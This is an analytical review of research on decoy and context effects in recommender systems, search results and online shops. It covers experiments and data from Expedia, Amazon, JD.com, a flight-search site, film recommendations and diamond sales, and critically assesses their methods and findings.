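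The model has a single best fit if the data are varied enough. For flights plotted by price and duration, three lists can be enough if the lists' averages don't lie on a straight line and each list contains three flights that don't either. In 276,593 hotel bookings from the travel site Expedia, Tomlinson and Benson found that users who saw more hotels on sale were willing to pay more, and that users chose more expensive hotels when the list had higher star ratings. They present these as correlations that experiments could follow up. Since the list affects choices only through its averages, the model can't represent one hotel dominating another. It is closer to the weights explanation of the decoy effect, which Castillo's experiment did not favour.

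Such correlations can be badly misleading when the data come from a recommender. *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson, 2021) shows why with an example about pets. Suppose there are 400 cat people, who choose a dog a quarter of the time, and 1,200 dog people, who choose a dog three quarters of the time. Nobody wants a fish, and listing one changes nobody's choice. But dog people are more likely than cat people to see a list that includes a fish, so dogs are chosen more often from those lists.

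| | See cat and dog | See cat, dog and fish |
|---|---|---|
| Cat people | 300, of whom 75 choose a dog | 100, of whom 25 choose a dog |
| Dog people | 300, of whom 225 choose a dog | 900, of whom 675 choose a dog |
| Everyone | 600, of whom 300 (50%) choose a dog | 1,000, of whom 700 (70%) choose a dog |

Adding a fish seems to raise the share of dogs from 50% to 70%. This violates regularity, just as a decoy effect does, although the fish influenced no one. A recommender creates the same problem whenever it picks lists to suit the user. Debiased UCB has some protection because it chooses its groups without regard to the customer, and the initial set of items in the simulation was random. But in a real shop, another program would choose that set for each customer. If it showed wealthy customers items whose groups happen to have a particular distance, the effect of their wealth would appear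 in the regression as a contrast effect.

One correction gives more weight to records from people who were less likely to see the list they saw. Cat people had a one in four chance of seeing the fish, so each of their 100 records counts four times. Dog people had a three in four chance, so each of their 900 records counts one and a third times. After weighting, the share of dogs is 62.5% both on the list with the fish and on the list without it. The correction works only if the shop has recorded whatever determined who saw which list.

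Tomlinson and colleagues reanalysed two surveys that researchers often use to demonstrate context effects, which cover how people in San Francisco travel to work and to the shops. The effects were statistically significant at first, but not after the team controlled for the travellers' characteristics. In the Expedia hotel data, significant context effects remained after similar controls, so some of them are probably real. Without those controls, the hotel analysis also overestimated the importance of price, because many users saw only hotels that already suited them and then chose the cheapest.

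More recent models can represent more complicated effects. *DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a neural network that separates the influence of one item on another, as in the decoy effect, from the joint influence of two or more items, as in the compromise effect. A designer can cap how many items interact by limiting the network's layers. A version restricted to the influence of single items and pairs fitted the San Francisco shopping trips almost as well as the full model.

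On Expedia bookings held out from training, the plain logit gave the hotel that the user booked a geometric mean probability of 7.2%. The best model without context effects gave it 7.6%, and DeepHalo gave it 8.0%. About half of DeepHalo's advantage over the logit therefore came from using a more flexible model, and only the rest can be due to context effects. Zhang and colleagues also interpret better predictions on the two San Francisco surveys as a sign that context effects matter, although Tomlinson and colleagues had found that those effects disappear after controlling for who the travellers are.

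Even with unlimited data, these models can't determine which item a decoy has affected. Zhang and colleagues explain that choice probabilities depend only on differences in utility, so without further assumptions the models can estimate only relative context effects. In the flight example, adding D changed the odds of A to B from 1.5 to 0.96. In a logit model, the difference in utility therefore moved by 0.45 in B's favour. D might have raised B's utility by 0.45, lowered A's by 0.45 or done some of each, and the purchases would be the same.

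To learn whether a contrast effect harms its customers, a shop would need evidence from after the purchase. It could show item Y alone to 1,000 randomly chosen customers and in its best group to another 1,000, then compare how many return it. Suppose 25 of the customers who see Y alone buy it and 2 return it, while 35 of those who see the group buy it and 7 return it. The group would have produced ten more purchases and five more returns. If returns rose only from 2 to 3, the extra buyers would be about as satisfied as the others, and the shop would have some reason to think the comparison had helped them.

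## Finding and removing decoys in recommendation lists

Debiased UCB learns from purchases, so it can correct for a contrast effect only after many customers have experienced it. Alexander Felfernig, Erich Teppan, Monika Mandl and other researchers in Austria had earlier looked for decoys more directly, by comparing the prices and other attributes of the items in a list before anyone had made a choice. The motive, according to *Implications of psychological phenomenons for recommender systems* (2008), was that marketers already used decoy and position effects, which recommender researchers had largely ignored.

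A shop can use the same calculation to remove a decoy or to choose one. In their teaching slides, *Consumer Decision Making and Configuration Systems*, Mandl, Felfernig and Teppan list several consequences of decoys for sales software, including that the seller can systematically push a target product. They also suggest the opposite use, reducing a target's dominance over the rest of the list.

### Two scores for every item

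An item's set-independent utility is a weighted sum. The software turns each attribute into a value v between 0, for the worst in the catalogue, and 1, for the best. It multiplies each value by the attribute's weight w and adds the results:

U(i) = Σₐ wₐ vₐ(i)

The set-dependent utility S adds the item's advantage over the other items shown. The slides include a 2008 formula for this advantage, called the dominance value. It compares an item with each of the others, one attribute at a time. Each difference is scaled by the attribute's range, weighted, and counted as positive or negative, and the total is divided by the number of other items. A general version, for a list of n items, is:

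advantage(i) = 1/(n − 1) × Σⱼ Σₐ wₐ × sign(vₐ(i) − vₐ(j)) × f(|vₐ(i) − vₐ(j)|)

S(i) = U(i) + advantage(i)

The function f determines how much a difference of a given size counts. The table shows both scores for three MP3 players from the slides, assuming catalogue prices from 250 to 500 euros, storage from 10 to 35 GB, and equal weight for the two attributes.

| Player | Price | Storage | U | S, plain differences | S, square roots |
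|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 euros | 30 GB | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| B | 300 euros | 20 GB | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| C | 450 euros | 25 GB | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.09 |

A beats C on both price and storage, while B has less storage than C, so C is a decoy for A.

If f leaves the differences unchanged, the score does not capture this. A and B both gain 0.10 from C's presence because each beats C by the same total amount. An item's advantage then depends only on how far its utility exceeds the list average, so items with equal utility always tie. Taking square roots gives small differences relatively more weight. A's two small wins over C then outweigh B's large win on price and small loss on storage, putting A 0.14 ahead of B.

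The warning sign in a list is two items with similar set-independent utility but very different gaps between each item's two scores. A gap alone is not enough to flag the list, since every above-average item has one.

Counting wins also works. Teppan and Felfernig do this with a diagram in their paper for the *RecSys 2011 Workshop on Human Decision Making in Recommender Systems* (Felfernig, Chen and Mandl, 2011). They draw an arrow from one item to another for each attribute on which the first is better. Among the MP3 players, three arrows start at A, two at B and one at C. Without C, one would start at A and one at B.

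These scores depend on the weights. For a customer who gives price a weight of 0.7, B has a utility of 0.68 and A has 0.52, so C would need to have a large effect to change her choice. A shop that applies equal weights to everyone would flag this list for her as well.

### An experiment with investments

The workshop paper reports an online experiment at the University of Klagenfurt with 535 valid sessions. Participants imagined they had 5,000 euros to invest. One group chose among public bonds, gold and mixed funds. A second group also saw a savings book, and a third also saw shares.

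| Investment | Return | Safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings book | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Public bonds | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Gold | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Mixed funds | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Shares | 8 | 1 | 9 |

None of these investments dominates another, so this was a test of the compromise effect, which Teppan and Felfernig treat as a type of decoy effect. Adding shares turns mixed funds from the riskiest option into a middle one. It also makes them look like a good trade, because choosing funds over shares trades two points of return for three of safety, a better rate than the four for five with bonds.

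More people chose funds when shares were on the list (p < 0.001). More people also chose bonds when the savings book was on the list, but that result is only suggestive (p = 0.079, even on a one-sided test). Nobody invested real money. In a second study, Teppan and Felfernig used real savings books from an Austrian consumer advice site and concluded that decoy effects matter for commercial products too.

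Participants in the first study generally preferred low risk to high return. A later, related experiment compared the effects of decoys, list position and risk aversion when the options were framed as gains, and risk aversion strongly dominated people's choices. A decoy that favours a risky product may therefore have little effect, and a shop that measured only the effect of decoys could overlook the main influence on its customers.

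### What it costs to remove a decoy

*Minimization of Product Utility Estimation Errors in Recommender Result Set Evaluations* describes decoy effects as omnipresent on result pages. Teppan and Felfernig designed an algorithm to reduce them. According to Mo, Matsumoto and colleagues (2022) in *Decoy Effect of Recommendation Systems on Real E-commerce Websites*, the algorithm computes the set-independent and set-dependent utilities of the top-ranked items, treats the difference between the two as a sign of a decoy effect, and rearranges the items to reduce it. They also report that user experiments supported the approach.

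The list of MP3 players shows that such a correction can make the recommended items worse. Suppose the shop replaces C with a player E that costs 420 euros and has 18 GB. Both A and B dominate E by equal amounts, so their set-dependent utilities are equal again. But E's own utility is 0.32, which is 0.08 lower than C's. The shop can't avoid this loss by choosing a third player that neither A nor B dominates, because any such player would have a utility above 0.40 and would already have ranked ahead of C.

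The shop could instead delete C and show only the other two players. If customers cared only about price and storage, they would lose nothing. But some may like C's design or trust its maker, and the software would be hiding a product they might have chosen for reasons it hasn't recorded. Moving C further down the page keeps it available but puts its seller at a disadvantage.

Removing decoys has a drawback, because they can shorten a difficult decision and make people more confident in it (Felfernig, Atas and colleagues, *Biases in Group Decisions*, 2018). A customer who hesitates between A and B may take longer without C. But A being better than C doesn't show whether she needs the extra 10 GB that A has over B, so her confidence is not evidence that she chose well.

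Some remedies leave the list unchanged. In one experiment that Felfernig and colleagues describe, groups of five or six people evaluated restaurants from reviews. Some reviews placed the negative arguments at the beginning and end, and others placed the positive ones there. The order changed the ratings when people gave a single star rating, but not significantly when they rated ambience, price, quality and location separately. Rating each attribute separately might also help someone choosing between A and B, although the experiment tested the position of arguments rather than decoys. Mo and colleagues cite research suggesting that bar charts of the attributes weaken decoy effects.

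### Decoys on Amazon and JD.com

A decoy on the third page of results is unlikely to affect a choice between two items on the first. Mo and colleagues therefore first studied which items people compare. They had 27 students shop for a computer monitor on Amazon Japan, Amazon Australia and the Chinese site JD.com, and recorded which items the students clicked over three pages of results. They treated two consecutive clicks as a comparison.

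| Site | Consecutive clicks in the same row | Expected by chance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Japan | 10.9% | 2.2% | 4.95 |
| Amazon Australia | 13.7% | 2.2% | 6.23 |
| JD.com | 13.0% | 2.8% | 4.64 |

The baseline assumes that clicks fall evenly on all 45 rows of an Amazon search or all 36 on JD.com. If every click had fallen on a single page, the expected figures would have been three times as high, and the students would still have clicked within a row at least 1.55 times as often as expected. Even this higher baseline is probably too low, since people tend to click near the top. The row is a convenient unit for finding decoys, but more than 85% of consecutive clicks on every site moved to a different row, so it leaves out many of the comparisons that shoppers make.

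The researchers then collected the top 100 results for "monitor" from each site every day for 30 days between November 2021 and January 2022. They recorded price, resolution, refresh rate and size, and looked for rows in which one monitor was a decoy for another. Each day's results contained an average of 4.6 such rows on Amazon Japan, 4.7 on Amazon Australia and 11.4 on JD.com. Amazon had four items to a row and JD.com had five, so these averages are 18%, 19% and 57% of the rows.

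To measure how strongly a row might bias choice, Mo and colleagues defined the intra-row decoy effect rate:

rate = (number of decoy combinations) / (n × C(n − 1, 2))

Here n is the number of items in the row, and C(n − 1, 2) is the number of pairs left after setting one item aside. The software takes each item in turn as a possible decoy, and each pair of the others as a possible target and competitor. A row of four gives 4 × 3 = 12 combinations. If the fourth monitor is a decoy for the third and nothing else dominates anything, two of the three pairs tested with the fourth monitor include the third, so the rate is 2/12, or about 0.17.

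The formula counts an item if either member of the pair dominates it. Read literally, this includes an item that both members dominate, such as player E, even though such an item should favour neither.

Over the month, the average rate was 0.147 on Amazon Japan (ranging from 0.10 to 0.20), 0.063 on Amazon Australia and 0.087 on JD.com. These averages are hard to reconcile with the counts of decoy rows. If they cover only rows with decoys, Amazon Japan's average should be at least 0.17, the lowest possible rate for a row of four with a decoy. If they cover all 25 rows, Amazon Japan's average can't exceed about 0.12, because only 4.6 rows on average have decoys and the rate for a row of four can't exceed 8/12. The row counts are therefore the safer measure of how common decoys were.

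### Testing the decoys on shoppers

A dominated monitor may not affect what people choose, so Mo and colleagues tested whether it did with 20 other students on copies of the three sites. The copies showed one row at a time, with the same dummy picture for every monitor. For each row, the students chose the monitor that interested them most, first in a version with each decoy replaced by a randomly selected non-decoy, and then in the original version.

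The students rarely chose the decoys, which had selection rates of 5% to 7%. On Amazon Japan, replacing the decoys reduced the average selection rate by 0.249 for targets and 0.115 for competitors, so the targets lost 2.17 times as much. The ratio was 5.02 on Amazon Australia and 4.18 on JD.com. In their conclusion, Mo and colleagues describe these three ratios as reductions in the decoy effect rate, but in their analysis each ratio is the targets' loss divided by the competitors' loss.

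Targets and competitors could both be expected to lose some choices, because the replacement monitor was more attractive than the decoy and drew choices from both. Targets lost more, which is the evidence for a decoy effect. On the Amazon sites, this could be partly because targets were more popular to begin with and had more choices to lose. That doesn't explain the result on JD.com, where the students chose competitors more often than targets but targets still lost more. However, everyone saw the decoy-free version first, so practice or fatigue could also have affected the comparison. The students made no real purchases, and a large experiment on a real flight-search site found no decoy effect.

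### Decoys that nobody placed

Mo and colleagues say that their rates are not evidence of intentional decoys. Decoys can easily arise by accident. If three products have unrelated price and quality and are listed from cheapest to most expensive, their quality can follow six equally likely orders. In two of the six, one product dominates another while the third offers a real alternative to both, so a third of random lists of three contain a decoy. The share rises to two thirds for random lists of four and 87% for lists of five.

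The sites had fewer decoys than this, as expected, since better monitors usually cost more and dominance is rarer when products differ in four attributes instead of two. But markets often produce dominated products, such as when one merchant charges more than another for the same screen, or an old model keeps its price after a better one comes out. A recommender may then place the two products together, because similar products tend to get similar scores.

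A regulator or researcher therefore can't infer intent from the number of decoys. A better test would compare the site's actual order with thousands of random shuffles of the same 100 monitors. If the actual order contained far more decoys than the shuffles, something in the ranking would be creating them. The cause could still be that the site groups similar products, so the researcher would also have to check which monitors the decoys favour. If the decoys mostly helped the monitors that earned the site the highest commission, and seldom helped those with low commissions, chance and similarity would be poor explanations.

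A bandit algorithm could produce even this pattern without any employee intending it. On Klenk's account, an accidental decoy is not manipulation. But if the company measures its decoys, then removes those that favour cheap products and keeps those that favour profitable ones, it is choosing how to influence its customers, even though it never added a product to a list.

### Decoys in search results

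Search engines return documents, which have no price or storage to compare, so researchers needed another definition of a decoy. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Decoy Effect In Search Interaction*, call one result a decoy for another if the two have similar text, appear within five places of each other and differ clearly in relevance. This definition is looser than the usual one because the decoy has to be worse than the target only in relevance, and there need not be a specific competitor that the decoy beats in at least one respect.

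Chen and colleagues looked for a decoy effect in records of 841 search sessions from three laboratory studies in which participants had used Chinese search engines. They compared results that had a decoy with similar results that had none. In two of the three datasets, the raw difference in clicks was not significant. After they controlled for the result's rank, the task and the user, results with a decoy got more clicks in all three. The logistic regression coefficients were 0.363, 0.217 and 0.879, which correspond to increases of about 44%, 24% and 141% in the odds of a click. In *Decoy Effect in Search Interaction*, an earlier pilot on the first two datasets, Chen and Sakai (2023) misread the coefficients as increases of 36.3% and 21.7% in the likelihood of a click.

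People may have clicked the targets more simply because they were more relevant. A result could have a decoy only if it was at least two grades more relevant than its neighbour, so every target came from the upper part of the scale. A comparison result could be up to two grades less relevant than the target it matched, and the regression did not control for relevance. Users also rated the targets as more useful, but the analysis gave every unclicked result a usefulness of zero, so extra clicks alone would have raised the average usefulness.

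In the third dataset, the increase in clicks was mostly in the easier tasks and almost disappeared in the harder ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that hard tasks make people think more carefully. However, the dataset had only six tasks, so they compared just three easier tasks with three harder ones.

Chen and colleagues also proposed a score for search systems, called DEJA-VU, for "DEcoy Judgement and Assessment VUlnerability":

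DEJA-VU = 1 − exp(d − r)

Here r is the number of highly relevant results in the part of the list under study, and d is the number of those that have a decoy. A higher score is better. A list with three highly relevant results, two of them with decoys, scores 1 − exp(−1), or 0.63. If all three had decoys, it would score 0. A list with no relevant results also scores 0, so a useless system can't score well just by having no decoys.

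The researchers applied the score to six retrieval systems, using two standard test collections with 43 and 54 topics. One of these systems, BM25, is an older method that matches words, and the other five use neural language models. The table gives average scores for the first ten results, along with nDCG, a common measure of how well a system places relevant results near the top.

| System | DEJA-VU, 2019 | nDCG, 2019 | DEJA-VU, 2020 | nDCG, 2020 |
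|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCT-ColBERT | 0.974 | 0.720 | 0.914 | 0.688 |
| SPLADE++ | 0.948 | 0.731 | 0.910 | 0.720 |
| ANCE | 0.947 | 0.645 | 0.846 | 0.646 |
| SBERT | 0.940 | 0.693 | 0.846 | 0.634 |
| uniCOIL | 0.914 | 0.643 | 0.834 | 0.652 |
| BM25 | 0.885 | 0.506 | 0.756 | 0.480 |

BM25 comes last because it found fewer highly relevant documents, although it returned the fewest decoy pairs of all six systems when Chen and colleagues looked at fewer than 100 results. The formula depends only on r − d, the number of highly relevant results without a decoy. A list with ten highly relevant results, seven of them with decoys, therefore gets the same score of 0.95 as a list with three highly relevant results and no decoys, even though someone using the first list would encounter seven decoys.

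Chen and colleagues call DEJA-VU a heuristic and suggest averaging it with a measure of relevance. On the 2019 collection, this puts TCT-ColBERT ahead of SPLADE++, by 0.847 to 0.840, although SPLADE++ has the higher nDCG. But averaging counts relevance twice. A developer who wanted to know how exposed users are to decoys would learn more from d/r, the share of highly relevant results that have a decoy, reported next to nDCG. That share would be 70% for the first list and zero for the second.

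## Do decoys change what real customers buy?

A results page can contain many decoys without any of them changing what people buy with their own money. Three studies seem to disagree about whether decoys have that effect. *No Evidence of Attraction Effect Among Recommended Options* (Rafai, Babutsidze and colleagues, 2022) found no general decoy effect on a flight-search site. *The Decoy Effect and Recommendation Systems* (Mousavi, Adamopoulos and Bockstedt, 2023) found that a decoy helped the film it was meant to promote in one kind of list and hurt it in another. *Profiting from the Decoy Effect* (Wu and Cosguner, 2020) estimated that the effect raised an online diamond retailer's gross profit by 14.3%.

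| | Flights | Films | Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Experiment on a working website | Laboratory experiment | Statistical model of past sales |
| Data | 146,851 searches from about 44,000 browsers | 632 participants | Sales of individual diamonds at one retailer |
| Source of the decoys | Real flights that the site highlighted | Films that the researchers added to a list | Diamonds already on sale |
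| Outcome | Clicking through to a seller | Choosing a film, or none | How quickly each diamond sold |

Part of the disagreement is older than these studies, since psychologists and marketing researchers had already argued over whether the decoy effect appears at all outside a narrow kind of experiment.

### Numbers, pictures and tastes

By 2014, dozens of experiments had reported a decoy effect, but most had described the options only in numbers, such as a price and a quality rating. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, argued that the effect may depend on this format, because numbers make some comparisons much easier. A buyer can calculate that moving up to one car costs $1,000 for each extra mile per gallon and moving up to the next costs $7,000, but can't do a similar calculation when choosing between a cherry drink and a grape one.

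Frederick and colleagues ran 19 studies in which people could see, taste or otherwise judge at least one attribute without a number. In one, people tasted cherry and grape Kool-Aid, a soft drink, and some also tasted a half-strength grape version as the decoy. In another, people chose hotel rooms from photographs and prices. With a decoy added, the target's share rose in three studies, by at most five percentage points, and fell in 14. Some of these falls came from people choosing the decoy, which took up to 13% of choices. Only the change for bottled water was significant at the 1% level. The target's share fell from 70% to 52% when the researchers added a brand called Duck Fart Spring Water. The researchers also failed to reproduce five earlier studies that had found the effect with more realistic options.

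They then tested whether the way probabilities are shown changes the decoy's effect. In one experiment, 507 people could choose a 73% chance of winning $197 or a 28% chance of winning $516. Some also saw a decoy for the riskier gamble, a 23% chance of winning $507. When people read the probabilities as numbers, the decoy raised the riskier gamble's share of choices from 14% to 28%. When they saw each probability as the shaded part of a wheel, its share was 24% without the decoy and 26% with it. A second experiment, with 791 people and smaller prizes, had similar results.

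Huber, Payne and Puto replied that the effect occurs only if people notice that the target beats the decoy, and don't already have a strong preference between the target and the competitor or a strong dislike of the decoy. Simonson made a similar point in an interview quoted in Berger's *Stanford Marketing Researcher Explores the "Decoy Effect"*. He suggested that someone looking at pictures on television screens may judge each picture by itself instead of comparing them.

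This reply does not easily explain the results with the wheels. In a third experiment, people looking at similar wheels estimated, on average, the 73% chance at 71% and the 28% chance at 28%. People also rarely chose the decoys. They apparently recognised which gamble was worse, yet the decoy had no effect on their choice between the other two.

Later experiments support the view that format matters, although the dividing line may not be between numbers and pictures. *Empirical Validation of the Attraction Effect Using Randomized Field Experiments* (Kato, Hashimoto and Hoshino, 2024) reports that Yang and Lynn tested 91 choices in 2014 and found a significant effect in 24% of those that used only numbers and 4% of those that used words or images. The second figure is about what chance alone would produce. *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli* (Brendl et al., 2023), with samples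 running to thousands of people, found robust decoy effects when people could see differences in amount, such as one bottle holding twice as much as another. The effect reversed with differences in kind, such as colour. But a shaded wheel also shows an amount, so this distinction doesn't explain why the wheels removed the effect.

Online shops mix these formats. According to Rafai and colleagues, Huber, Payne and Puto conceded that computer experiments may be a poor guide to shops where customers can handle the goods, but argued that this objection is weaker online, where a product's quality is often shown only as a rating. Flight-search sites list a price and a duration for every option, so they should suit the decoy effect well.

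### Highlighting decoys on a flight-search site

Rafai and colleagues ran their experiment over several months of 2019 with data from Amadeus, a travel technology company that employed two of the five researchers. The site showed the cheapest flight and the fastest one in a panel above its main results. Some users saw only these two flights in the panel. Others also saw a third, labelled "Featured", which was usually a decoy.

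The researchers couldn't invent flights or change prices, so the software looked for decoys among the real results. The target, either the fastest or the cheapest flight, had to dominate its decoy. A decoy for the fastest flight also had to be quicker than the cheapest flight, and a decoy for the cheapest flight had to cost less than the fastest. If several flights qualified, the software picked the one that left closest to the target's departure time. If it found decoys for both targets, it chose between them at random.

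On average, the cheapest flight cost about $540 and took 24 hours, while the fastest cost about $940 and took 14. The outcome was whether users clicked through to a seller's website, because the site didn't record bookings.

| Users who chose | Rates compared | Smallest difference the study would probably have detected |
|---|---|---|
| Any flight | 16.92% and 17.26% | 1.0 point |
| The highlighted cheapest or fastest flight | 5.04% and 5.15% | 0.6 points |
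| The target, against the competitor | 2.03% and 2.08% | 0.5 points |

The first two rows compare users who saw the decoy version with those who didn't. The third covers only searches where the software chose the target at random. None of the differences was statistically significant. The article's text and tables are inconsistent about which rate belongs to which group, so even the direction of these small differences is unclear. The last column, calculated from the published test statistics, gives the difference that the study had an 80% chance of detecting.

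Half a point is a quarter of the target's usual rate, so the study could have missed a commercially important effect. It was better able to detect effects as large as those seen in laboratories. About half of the users who chose one of the two flights chose the target. If the decoy had added nine points to that share, as in the 1982 experiment, it would have risen to about 59%, an increase the study would almost certainly have detected. The study would probably have missed an increase of three or four points.

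Rafai and colleagues also report a Bayes factor of 39 for the target, meaning that the data were 39 times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one. This figure depends on how large a real effect is assumed to be. The researchers used a standard setting in which a typical effect would raise the target's rate from 2% to about 12%. Their data are strong evidence against an effect that large, but not against a rise from 2% to 2.2%.

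To see whether particular circumstances had hidden the effect, the researchers divided the searches by list length, trip price, device, time before departure, and how much the cheapest and fastest flights differed. Only searches made more than four weeks before departure showed a significant difference, with 2.26% of users choosing the target and 1.72% the competitor. One such result among 12 comparisons could easily be due to chance. Because each group was smaller than the full sample, the comparisons could detect only differences of about a third of the usual rate or more. It is therefore unlikely that long lists or high stakes were hiding a large effect, but they could have hidden a modest one.

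Several explanations remain. The decoys were in the main list in both versions, so the experiment tested the effect of highlighting a decoy, not of adding one. Rafai and colleagues doubt that this matters, since a search returned 38 flights on average and few users would have considered them all. Flights differ in airline and departure time, so a flight that is worse on price and duration may still suit someone better. Users could also search again later or look on another site, which would give them time to form a firmer preference.

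Earlier experiments on mock shopping and crowdfunding pages found decoy effects, but the researchers could choose a decoy's attributes to make the effect as large as possible. Rafai and colleagues suggest that decoys may work better for companies that set their own prices than for search sites that can only rearrange what others sell.

### When a decoy makes people doubt the recommender

Mousavi and colleagues studied whether a decoy changes what people think of the recommender, which the flight experiment did not examine. Participants in their laboratory rated at least 20 of 100 films and then saw lists of five recommended films. Some lists were personalised, using an algorithm that predicted from each participant's ratings which films she would like. The other lists contained films with high average ratings from everyone. The system explained its method in a note at the top of the page.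 Participants could choose none of the films.

Adding a decoy increased demand for the target in the non-personalised lists. In the personalised lists, it reduced that demand, and more people chose nothing.

Mousavi and colleagues attribute the difference to expectations. People expect a list of popular films to include some that don't suit them. But if a list is presented as matched to a person's taste and includes a film clearly worse than the one beside it, that person may doubt the other recommendations too. The researchers found that decoys in personalised lists lowered people's opinion of the recommendations and of the system's reliability.

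An example with invented numbers shows how a loss of trust in the list could hide an ordinary decoy effect. Suppose that 60 of 100 people choose a film from a list without a decoy, and 40% of those 60, or 24 people, choose the target. Adding a decoy raises the target's share among those who choose to 50%, but so many people lose confidence in the list that only 44 choose anything. The target then gets 22 choices, two fewer than before, even though the comparison with the decoy worked in its favour.

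Follow-up work, which *Studying User Behavior in Digital Platforms* (Mousavi, 2023), a doctoral dissertation, also covers, tested the explanation further. One study examined the mechanism itself. Another repeated the experiment with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and found the same pattern of choices. The researchers also checked the role of the films' quality and of how noticeable the decoy was. Each participant saw a personalised and a non-personalised list in succession, so a poor recommendation in the first could have affected how they judged the second. A further analysis therefore compared different people instead of the same people across lists, and the main result held.

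The evidence that decoys do harm in personalised lists is somewhat firmer than the evidence that they help in non-personalised ones. *Personalization and the Decoy Effect* (Mousavi, Bockstedt and Adamopoulos, 2021), an early short version of the work, reported only that a decoy did not hurt non-personalised recommendations. The laboratory participants were also about 19 years old on average, and they could easily choose no film, whereas someone who needs to fly home for a funeral has to choose a flight even if the recommendations are poor.

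Still, the result is a problem for the Adobe plan to fit biases to each customer, because decoys backfired in personalised lists. Making the decoy less conspicuous could weaken its effect, since people usually have to notice that a decoy is worse than the target for it to work. In a personalised list, noticing this also makes them doubt the system. The dissertation describes similar doubts about sponsored items in personalised lists. People reacted badly to these items even when they matched their preferences, and worse when the system presented them as a close match.

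Loss of trust is a less convincing explanation for the flight result. The flight panel was not presented as matched to the user's taste, so the film experiment suggests it should have produced a conventional decoy effect. The unexplained "Featured" label might have made some users suspicious, but the share who clicked through to any seller did not fall significantly.

### Diamonds that beat other diamonds

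The third study began when Wu was shopping for an engagement ring. According to UBC Sauder, the University of British Columbia's business school, he noticed that prices on online diamond marketplaces changed constantly and that better diamonds sometimes cost less than worse ones. A 1.05-carat diamond dominates a one-carat diamond of the same price if the two are otherwise identical. Wu tracked the sales of individual diamonds on a large jewellery site, and he and Cosguner used the data to estimate what such pairs were worth to the retailer.

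Their model estimates each diamond's hazard, which is roughly the probability that it will sell today if it hasn't sold yet. The model is proportional, meaning that each influence multiplies the hazard. If shoppers notice that a diamond beats another one, the model multiplies its hazard by some factor m. Because they may not notice, the model also estimates a probability of detection, q. In a simplified version, the average effect on a dominating diamond is:

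average multiplier = 1 + q × (m − 1)

Wu and Cosguner estimated that shoppers detected dominance only 11% to 25% of the time, but that detection made the dominating diamond 1.8 to 3.2 times as likely to sell at any given moment. In the simplified formula, this gives an average increase in sales of between 9% (using the two lowest figures) and 55% (using the two highest), depending on which detection rate goes with which multiplier.

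This makes the diamond and flight results easier to reconcile. An increase of 9% would have been too small for the flight experiment to detect, although one of 55% should have been obvious. The flight site placed the decoy right beside the target, which should have made it easier to notice than one diamond among thousands. But flights are harder to compare in one respect, because a flight that is otherwise better may leave inconveniently early in the morning.

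The sales records don't show what any shopper noticed, so the detection rate has to be inferred. If 10% of shoppers detect the dominance and sales to them triple, the average is the same as if 20% detect it and sales to them double. Separating these cases requires further assumptions or variation in how easy dominance is to notice. Diamonds with many decoys could help, because shoppers would be more likely to notice at least one of them.

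Past sales data also have a more basic problem. A diamond usually dominates others because it is good value. If its price falls by $500, it dominates more of its rivals, but it would also sell faster to customers who never saw them. Unless the model accounts for price and quality very accurately, the faster sales will look like a decoy effect. Differences that buyers can see but the data don't include, such as how a stone looks in its photograph, could also distort the estimate. An experiment avoids this problem by randomly choosing which customers see the decoy.

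The 14.3% figure is likewise the model's comparison between the actual market and one without the decoy effect, not a change the retailer observed. It is also little evidence of whether customers were better off. A shopper who was about to buy the one-carat diamond gains if she notices the larger one at the same price, but one who had planned to spend half as much may have bought a more expensive diamond than she wanted.

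### Asking sellers to add decoys

Kato and colleagues tried to study decoys experimentally in a market where sellers create their own. On pixivFANBOX, a Japanese service, fans pay artists a monthly subscription. An artist might offer one plan for 300 yen and another with better rewards for 500 yen. A third plan with the same rewards as the 500-yen plan, but priced at 1,000 yen, would be a decoy for it. In late 2022, the researchers emailed 7,584 randomly selected artists to suggest adding such a plan, and did not email 994 others.

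Only 4.4% of the artists who got the email added a decoy plan, compared with 0.9% of those who didn't get it. The researchers estimated how adding a decoy changed sales for artists who did so because of the email. Across all artists, the estimated increase in sales was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.054). For artists whose earlier sales were in the middle half, the increase was significant and came from more subscribers rather than more money per subscriber.

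The size of the effect is not credible. Taken literally, the estimate for the middle group means that sales were multiplied by more than 300, although Kato and colleagues describe it as an increase of 5.7%. The overall estimate also implies that artists who got the email sold about a fifth more than those who didn't, even though only about one in 28 had added a plan because of it. The email may have affected sales in other ways, such as by reminding artists to promote their pages, or the two groups may have differed by chance. The analysis also left out artists with no sales before or after the emails, and the emails could have affected which artists were left out.

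The decoy on this service is also unusual because some customers may not consider it inferior. A fan who chooses this expensive plan pays 1,000 yen for 500 yen's worth of rewards, but she gives her favourite artist more money, which may be what she wants. The experiment is modest evidence that adding a third plan can attract subscribers, but it doesn't establish that they came because of a decoy effect.

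### When a decoy is a practical risk

Decoys are most likely to affect customers when a page describes options by a few comparable amounts and places the decoy beside its target. This is more typical of phone tariffs, loans and subscription plans than of films or clothes. The flight experiment shows that even such a page may produce no large effect, particularly if customers can take their time and look elsewhere. Someone who has to choose quickly between two unfamiliar tariffs, and has no settled preference, is more likely to be swayed than someone who has compared flights for a week.

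The risk is greater when the company controls the options as well as their order. A telephone company can create a tariff slightly worse than the one it wants to sell, adjust the decoy's price until sales of the other tariff rise, and keep the decoy on the page for years. A marketplace that also sells its own products has some of the same freedom.

Personalisation may offer some protection, because customers punish a recommender that shows them something clearly unsuitable. But it can also help a company find the people who are influenced by decoys. Rafai and colleagues give an example based on one of their exploratory results, which they warn may be due to chance. If decoys helped their targets in early searches and hurt them in later ones, a site that wanted to sell faster flights could show decoys for the fastest flight to early searchers and decoys for the cheapest flight to late ones.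 Both groups would then move towards the faster and usually more expensive flight.

A small effect can still matter on a large platform. If a decoy moved 2% of a million travellers from the cheapest flight to the fastest, 20,000 people would switch. At the average prices in the flight experiment, they would pay about $8 million more in total and save about ten hours each, which some of them would consider worth the extra money.

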